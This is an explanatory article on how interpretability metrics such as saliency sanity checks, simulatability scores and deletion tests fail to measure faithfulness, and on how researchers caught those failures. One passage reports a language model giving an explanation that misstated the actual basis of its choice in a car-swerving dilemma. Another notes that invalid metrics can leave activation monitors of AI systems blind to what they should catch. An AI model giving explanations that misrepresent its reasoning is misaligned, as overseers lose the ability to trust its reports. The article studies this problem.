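# Construct validity failures in interpretability metrics and how they were caught

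## What it means for an interpretability metric to be valid

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its metrics rate how accurate an explanation of a network is, or how well a tool for reading a network's internals works. In many documented cases, such a metric turned out to measure something else, such as how the network reacts to damaged inputs or how natural the explanation looks to a reader. Psychologists have had the same problem with intelligence and personality tests for about a century, and they call it a failure of construct validity.

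A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones before, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Anyone who has the network can record them all, but the record for one paragraph of text can run to many millions of numbers, and it doesn't by itself explain what the network computes. An explanation is a shorter description of that computation. It may be a list of the input words that mattered most to the output, a sentence about what one internal unit responds to, or a diagram of the few components that produce some behaviour.

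### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The position paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model's computation, and the reverse is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a second program, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each of the model's decisions. The text reads well because the training rewarded text of that sort, but nothing ties it to the model's computation. For the opposite case, suppose that a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays has learned to read the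 lettering that one hospital, with many very sick patients, prints in the corner of its films. A heat map that highlights the lettering and not the lungs is faithful, but a radiologist would probably reject it as broken. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending alongside an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction.

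Asking people whether an explanation is right cannot measure its faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg write of human judges, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Comparing explanations with human annotations doesn't work either, since the annotations record what the model should have used. Improvement in people's work when they have the explanations also doesn't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately explains the model's behavior.

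Although all of a network's activations can be inspected, they may not show which explanation is correct, because more than one can fit them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) express the general problem in terms of probability in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for the hidden mechanism. Any account of how the two are related has the form p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o), and one can freely change q, the part about the mechanism, without changing p(o), the part that the data can test. More data of the same kind will therefore not help. With networks, unlike people, researchers can also switch off any component and observe the effect. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. When one is switched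 off, another takes over, so the experiment makes a working pathway appear to have no effect. The paper recommends more targeted intervention, which rules out some explanations but is not guaranteed to leave only one.

Researchers score an explanation's faithfulness by a proxy, something that should hold if the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the proxies then in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so an explanation method should treat them alike. The second is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs when its decisions are similar, so the explanations should be similar too. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, so erasing the important ones should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg endorse none of the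 three. If an assumption is false for a given network, the metric still produces a score, and researchers can't detect the problem from the score alone.

The validity of interpretability metrics is a pressing issue because developers now monitor AI systems partly by reading their activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. If the metric used to evaluate a monitor is invalid, the monitor could score well and still miss the behaviour it is meant to catch.

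### Construct validity and reliability

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the word "construct" for a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its stated construct. For most interpretability metrics, that construct is faithfulness.

Cronbach and Meehl's leading example shows when the question of construct validity arises. Scores on a test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. Reporting this correlation requires no interpretation, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also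 correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, although a measure of ambition should. Together, these findings make the ambition explanation look poor and the anxiety explanation look fairly good, though no single result proves that X measures anxiety.

On this view, validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory problem that requires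 creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, which puts that share between 36 and 84 per cent. AI researchers have been slow to ask such questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition at all.

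Reliability is the degree to which a metric gives the same score when someone measures the same thing again. A metric can be reliable without being valid, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, two thermometers side by side on a sunny wall might both show 31 °C at noon on a run of identical clear days, while the air is at 24 °C, because their bulbs absorb sunlight. Similarly, Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that if the tasks given to AI agents are skewed, the judges who grade the agents can agree completely and still be grading something other than the intended ability. Stability isn't always a good sign, either. Cronbach and Meehl note that its meaning depends on the theory of the construct. A test of passing moods that gave the same result every week would be suspect for that reason.

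The thermometer on the wall has construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that its reading responds to something outside the construct, in this case direct sunlight. In the shade it measures air temperature well, but it is still a poor measure of how cold a walker will feel because it doesn't register wind. This second error is construct underrepresentation, where a score misses part of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe examples of both errors in psychology. Measuring an animal's hunger by the hours since its last meal leaves out the energy it has spent since then. A test of skill at interpreting data partly measured a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. In interpretability, a score has construct-irrelevant variance if it changes because garbled text disrupts the network. A score underrepresents faithfulness if it tests whether the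 highlighted words matter but not whether the other words do.

A construct can't be observed directly, but a metric's validity can be checked by comparing it with other measures. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several constructs by several methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same construct that use different methods. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement between measures of constructs that ought to differ. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with reliability shown by agreement between methods as similar as possible and validity by agreement between methods as different as possible.

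The tables Campbell and Fiske assembled from earlier work were mostly discouraging. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The method of measurement evidently mattered far more than the trait. In another table, three subtests of "social intelligence", meaning skill with people, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but each correlated at .31 to .48 with the subtest of ordinary mental alertness that used a similar type of task. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

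Agreement between metrics is weak evidence of their validity until we know what else they have in common. Mukundan and colleagues warn that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. For example, if two faithfulness scores both rely on deleting words from the input, any odd response the network has to the gaps will affect both scores.

### A bad explanation or a bad metric

Suppose an explanation method always highlights the longest words in a sentence, regardless of how the network uses them. A metric should give this bad method a low score. If it gives a high score instead, the metric has failed, and this is the kind of failure that "construct validity failure" refers to. Bad explanation methods matter here mainly because they can be used to test metrics.

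A low faithfulness score may mean that the explanation is poor or that the metric is poor. It is hard to tell which, because a researcher usually has only the score. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with two psychological tests that should agree but don't. Either test may be at fault, or the psychologist may have formulated the construct badly.

Two metrics can also disagree without either being at fault. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares scores that can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a network calls a film review positive if it contains either "superb" or "delightful", and a review contains both words. An explanation highlights only "superb". If we keep only that word, the verdict is still positive, so the explanation scores very well on a test of whether the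 highlighted words are enough to produce the verdict. If we delete only that word, the verdict is still positive because "delightful" remains, so the explanation scores very badly on a test of whether the verdict depends on the highlighted words. Both results are correct, but the tests measure different properties, and the highlighted word alone doesn't show which property the explanation was meant to have.

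Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why scores may disagree: people dispute what faithfulness is, they agree on that but fill in its details differently for different uses, or they agree on the details too and the scores differ only through measurement error. They argue that the scores they studied differ mainly in the details, and that the choice between them should depend on how the explanation will be used. If so, disagreement between two metrics is not enough to show that either is invalid. An author who runs one of the tests and reports the result as faithfulness without qualification is still making a mistake, because that score misses part of the construct as stated. Shanklin and colleagues also allow that some choices, such as what to put in place of a deleted feature, may be a source of measurement error.

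### Null and positive controls

Laboratory scientists can test an instrument more directly by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. A null control is a case known to lack the property being measured, so a valid metric should give it a low score. The best-known example is a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how neuroscientists in 2009 put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It had tested many spots without correcting for their number, so some passed by chance.

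The counterpart in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The same paper fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of the language model BERT and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was favourable. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for significance. These are easy to deal with, because correcting for the number of tests removes them. A harder case is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, which was also more accurate than one might expect with an untrained network.

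How to interpret that last result depends on the claim being tested. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so the activations still carry traces of which words went in, and a probe can learn from those traces that "wonderful" goes with praise. The probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network has learned to represent sentiment. Testing the second claim requires a comparison with the randomised network rather than with guessing. The paper therefore recommends a range of nulls, including networks with only some layers randomised and partly trained networks, because each rules out a different alternative explanation. AI benchmarks can also produce false positives. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

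A metric that gave every explanation a score of zero would pass any null control, so validation also needs a positive control, a case in which the right answer is known and a valid metric should score high. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of a scale of attitudes toward the Church, which compared the scores of churchgoers with those of people who did not attend. If the groups had not differed, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt. Interpretability researchers can build a known case instead of having to find one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls for tasks with a known ground truth and for "model organisms", networks that researchers understand well enough to use as test beds.

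Positive controls are a weaker test when the right answer is uncertain. Churchgoing is only a rough guide to attitude, so Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between group and score. When an engineer writes a mechanism into a network by hand, the mechanism is known exactly, and a metric's failure to detect it is stronger evidence against the metric. But networks built by hand tend to be small and tidy. When researchers instead train a network to show some behaviour, they know what it does but may still be wrong about how it does it.

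## Explanations that look right to people

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows how much each pixel mattered to a network's output. It is one kind of attribution, an explanation that scores every part of an input by its importance. Researchers devised many ways to compute saliency maps during the 2010s and often chose between them by criteria that amounted to whether the map looked right.

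### Making and judging a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Let S(x) be the highest score for an image x. The gradient map E(x) = ∂S/∂x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which that score changes as the pixel's value changes. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient there is 5. A computer finds all these rates at once by working backwards through the layers from the score to the pixels. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) give the reasoning behind the method in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*: a part of the input is important if a small change to it causes a big change in the output.

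Gradient maps tend to be speckled and hard to read, so researchers looked for variants that give cleaner pictures. One of them, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients during the backward pass at each of the network's ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, remark that the resulting maps look more appealing than plain gradient maps but are not better in any clear sense.

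The most common way to judge the maps was to look at them. In localisation, a more formal method, someone draws a box or an outline round the object in the picture, and the map scores high if its values concentrate inside it. For text, annotators mark the words that justify a label, and the score is the overlap between their marks and the words the explanation highlights. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark for hate-speech detection that uses such marks as ground truth. Other studies asked users to rate explanations.

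All four methods reward plausibility. For the X-ray network that relies on a hospital's lettering, a faithful map would get a very low localisation score, while a map that always traced the lungs would get a high one. A localisation score measures faithfulness only if we already know that the network relies on the object, which is usually what we wanted to learn from the map.

### Destroying what the network learned

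*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on people's judgment of what a good map looks like. An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned, so the tests remove that learning and check whether the map changes. The damaged network serves as a null control for the saliency method.

The first test randomises the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Experimenters compute a map for an image using the intact network, then replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights remain. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet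 photographs, in 17 stages. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They compared the maps using three measures. Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance, and they computed it on both the signed and the absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two maps patch by patch. The third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

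| Method | How it computes the map | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score with each pixel | Map changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Outline of the object stayed visible, but signs became unrelated |
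| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Outline of the object stayed visible, but signs became unrelated |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without the negative values at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

Whether a method passed could depend on the similarity measure. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the unsigned correlation stayed well above zero, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues judged that GradCAM passed, but its maps had high SSIM scores, close to those of the two guided methods.

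The outline persists in methods that multiply the gradient by the input because the background of an MNIST image is all zeros. The product is zero there whatever the gradient is, so the digit stands out even if the gradients are pure noise.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Since the labels no longer related to the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of the digit, and someone who saw only the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

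An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. To explain why this might happen, they analysed a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is Σ aₖ wₖ over the nine filter positions that include it, where wₖ is a filter weight and aₖ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. In an even region, all the units are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from its surroundings and the edge shows up in the map, even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something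 similar happens in deep networks.

An uninformative map can persuade people if it traces the edges in an image. In a typical photograph of a bird, many of the sharp edges belong to the bird, so a map of the edges will look like evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape. It would probably do well on localisation too.

### The validity of the randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as sanity checks and wrote that they did not intend a verdict on existing methods. Others later used the similarity score to measure quality, ranking a method higher the more its maps changed under randomisation. This made the test itself a metric, and it turned out to have validity problems of its own.

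Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task confounds the result. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A trained network responds to the digit, and so does a random one, because there is nothing else to respond to. Highlighting the digit may be correct in both cases, and then the similarity of the maps tells us nothing about the saliency method. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, they average over several tasks:

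Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

In this formula, S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case where every task is an ordinary one, such as naming the digit.

They then built tasks on which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network concentrated on the espresso, while the map for a random network covered both halves. These tasks are also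 positive controls, because their design determines what a correct map should highlight, and guided backpropagation passed.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists largely of example maps compared by eye, and the reliability of such comparisons is part of what is in dispute. The examples are still enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the network. Their objection is strongest for MNIST. ImageNet photographs usually have backgrounds that a network could use, so it's less obvious that a random network and a trained one should produce the same map.

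Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The first concerns SSIM. For two maps A and B, one of the factors in the index is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A "saliency method" that drew fresh random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score, although its maps contain no information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient method's good result may come from its noisiness.

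The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map ought to stay partly the same. If the intact lower layers do not respond to some feature, such as the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map must leave it blank before and after randomisation. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for comparing two equally numerous groups of activations. If the activations in one group are ten times as large, random weights give the group with smaller activations the greater positive contribution to a unit at most about 3 per cent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the scores for the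 1,000 labels clearly correlated with their old values.

Binder and colleagues began looking for these problems because another kind of test ranked the methods very differently. They blurred the patches that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient methods. Blurring produces unnatural images, as they acknowledge, so the disagreement doesn't show which test is right. Binder and several co-authors also had a stake in the result because they had helped invent LRP, but anyone can check the point about SSIM with a few lines of arithmetic.

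*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents two repaired versions of the test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly disturbed copies of the image before the comparison, and it randomises from the bottom layer up. With the averaging, the gradient methods scored worse and guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

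Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts each map's values into a histogram and computes the entropy ξ, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy once the network is fully random:

q = (ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

This reversed the original ranking and put guided backpropagation above the gradient methods. But entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, not where in the image it occurs. If randomisation moved all the highlighting from the dog to the grass, the score could still be zero. The new test also sometimes fails a null control. Hedström and colleagues included a purely random map among the methods, and in some settings it ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image) or a version of LRP. They also scored each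 test from 0 to 1 on how steady it is under slight disturbances and how strongly it reacts to severe ones. Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74, against 0.52 to 0.69 for the original.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the original test and conclude that its result should only be pass or fail. If a map stays the same while the network's output changes, the method can't be explaining that output, which is why an edge detector fails. The test can't rank methods whose maps do change, and passing it is no evidence of faithfulness, because noise also passes. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues examined, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all of those methods passed and the test alone gives little reason to prefer one over another.

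### Ratings and real decisions

Ratings can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people, even when that is its aim and their reactions perhaps matter more directly. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and used a simulated AI to judge whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and explained its judgements either with four pictures of meals it treated as similar or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

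In the first experiment, 183 participants had to predict the AI's decision from the explanation. Researchers often use this as a proxy task, a cheaper substitute for testing the work that the system is meant to support. Participants predicted equally well with example pictures and ingredient lists, but they trusted the pictures more, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to use them. In the second experiment, a new group did the real task, judging the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The 65 participants who saw explanations trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63 per cent preferred them.

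On the real task, participants preferred the ingredient lists, even though they did better with example pictures when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with example pictures and 48 per cent with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar with both styles. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the pattern. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanations, whereas those making a real decision could skim them and accept the AI's advice. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and most preferred the example pictures, as in the proxy task.

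They repeated both experiments and got the same main results, though they used only one task and one pair of explanation styles. The study shows that trust and preference are unsafe measures of how useful an explanation is to people, even though usefulness is what they seem most closely related to. It does not test faithfulness, because there was no real network behind the explanations.

### Explanations that give away the answer

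The proxy task is a specific test of simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg list a simulatability test among the existing ways of testing faithfulness. In it, people see the input and the explanation and try to reproduce the model's decision. An explanation can help the observer by describing the model's reasons, but it can also help by containing the answer.

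In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in language models that answered questions and wrote explanations of their answers. One question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model answered "exhaustion", and its explanation mentioned being exhausted. An observer could match the two words without learning anything about how the model had reached its answer. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. They don't regard it as a fault in itself, because they estimate that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85 per cent of the time on a set of common-sense questions.

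Their adjusted score uses a second language model as the observer. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can guess the output from the explanation alone, without the question. The score is then

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where LAS₀ covers the explanations that don't leak and LAS₁ those that do. Each is the observer's accuracy with both question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 mislead the observer and lower it by 20. The plain average is a gain of 25 points, but LAS is only 5, because the two groups count equally.

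The adjustment changed the results substantially. On the common-sense questions, a model that explained each answer after choosing it let the observer predict 92.3 per cent of outputs, slightly more than the 90.1 per cent for explanations written by people. But its LAS was −1.3, against 14.7 for the human explanations. Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from crowd workers. The ratings didn't track LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

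LAS also needs validating. Three of the authors replaced the automatic observer on 600 examples, and their results for individual examples had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the automatic observer's. The correlation was 0.53 for the leakage judgement alone. An explanation could also score well on LAS by giving good reasons for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

A later version of the test largely avoids the leakage problem by giving the observer the answer from the start. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. An observer model saw the profile and the answer, then predicted what the first model would say about a similar real case that differed in at most two features. Their score is the share of the possible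 improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is one third. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Mayne and colleagues also gave the observer explanations from a second model that had given the same answer. These should be about as plausible, but the second model has no access to the first model's workings. They helped the observer less, even when the second model was stronger, which is good evidence that the score reflects more than plausible reasoning about the case.

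Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. Even a helpful explanation may name the wrong cause. Education and occupation tend to be correlated in real data, so citing education could improve predictions about a model that actually relies on occupation.

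### When plausibility is the right target

Modern language models write so fluently that plausibility ratings may no longer distinguish one explanation from another. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training models so that their explanations and answers depended on more similar parts of the input. Three annotators rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. The study used these ratings only to check that training hadn't made the explanations less plausible, and it measured the match between explanations and answers in other ways. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that perceived plausibility and current faithfulness scores need not improve together. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites recent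 work in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

Plausibility is still the right thing to measure when the claim is about users. If a hospital wants to know whether doctors find a system's explanations clear and convincing, it should ask them. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the choice of raters matters, because technical terms may impress a lay reader even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as nonsense. They also object to scoring plausibility against a single annotator's explanation. On a question such as whether a post is hate speech, people with different backgrounds give different reasons, and several of those reasons may be acceptable.

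They go further and suggest that people assess a model's explanation for themselves as an argument, rather than treat it as a report of how the model reached its answer. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether faithfulness matters seems to depend on what the reader does with the explanation. A doctor who checks the cited evidence against the scan can benefit from a good argument even if the model reached its answer another way, but the explanation needs to be faithful if the doctor uses it to decide how far to trust the model with the next patient.

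## Deleting the inputs an explanation calls important

A researcher can test an explanation without relying on human judgment by removing the parts of the input it highlights and measuring how much the network's output changes. Binder and colleagues did this by blurring the highest-scoring patches of an image. Deletion tests are among the most widely used measures of faithfulness for attributions, but they have a well-documented fault. The output may change because of the damage to the input as well as the loss of information.

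### Scores for images and for text

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores for saliency maps. To compute the deletion score, a program replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability that the network gives to its original label. Let f(x₋ₜ) be that probability after the program has replaced a fraction t of the pixels. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

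deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x₋ₜ) dt

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. If the probability is 0.9 for the intact image and 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after the program has replaced 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels, the area is about 0.25. If the probability falls more slowly, to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is about 0.55.

The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. If f(x₊ₜ) is the probability once a fraction t of them is back, then

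insertion = ∫₀¹ f(x₊ₜ) dt

and a high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that, unlike localisation, don't depend on human ideas of what matters.

For text, the usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven data sets. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for a text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

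comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. If the model gives its label a probability of 0.95 for the whole text, 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. When an explanation gives every word a graded score, the benchmark averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

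DeYoung and colleagues also scored random highlighting as a null control. On film reviews, it had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input, did better on both, with 0.187 and 0.093. Some of its lead may come from its similarity to the test, which also alters the input and records the network's response. DeYoung and colleagues offered the two scores as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

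### What a drop in confidence can mean

All four scores assume that if the network's confidence falls when we remove a feature, the network relied on that feature in the intact input. This inference holds only if removing the feature changes nothing else that affects the network. But covering parts of a photograph with grey squares adds sharp edges and flat areas that ordinary photographs lack. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Because training did not prepare the network for such images, its confidence may fall for reasons unrelated to the missing feature.

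An invented bird classifier shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that its confidence that a photograph shows a bird is

sigmoid(2 + 3a − 6e)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, a is 1 if the beak is visible and 0 if it isn't, and e is the amount of artificial edge in the image. Ordinary photographs have no artificial edge, so on them only the beak matters. One explanation correctly highlights the beak, and another highlights scattered background pixels.

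| Image | a | e | Confidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | – |
| Beak masked as one block | 0 | 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Scattered background pixels masked | 1 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.443 |

The wrong explanation wins by a wide margin because masking scattered pixels creates far more edge than masking one block. If we could mask both regions without creating any edge, confidence would fall to 0.881 for the beak and not at all for the background. The wrong explanation wins whenever the number set to 6 in the formula is above about 4.3, and training on ordinary photographs provides no evidence about what that number should be. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), which proposes a standard documentation card for such metrics, lists selecting features whose removal creates severe artefacts as a way to game the deletion score.

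Petsiuk and colleagues noted that if an oval region appears on a plain canvas, the classifier may confidently classify it as a balloon, and they started insertion from a blurred image to make this less likely. For deletion they kept the constant colour, explaining that "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible" and that a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. But a faster drop is better evidence only if losing the feature causes it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is still the safer of the two scores, because its version of deletion starts from the real image and its version of insertion starts from a black one.

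Deleting words causes a similar problem. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME, which means that the model was more confident when it had only fragments of the text. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may be erratic on fragments, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

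### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy after deleting pixels comes from the damage alone. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every image with the average colour, the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

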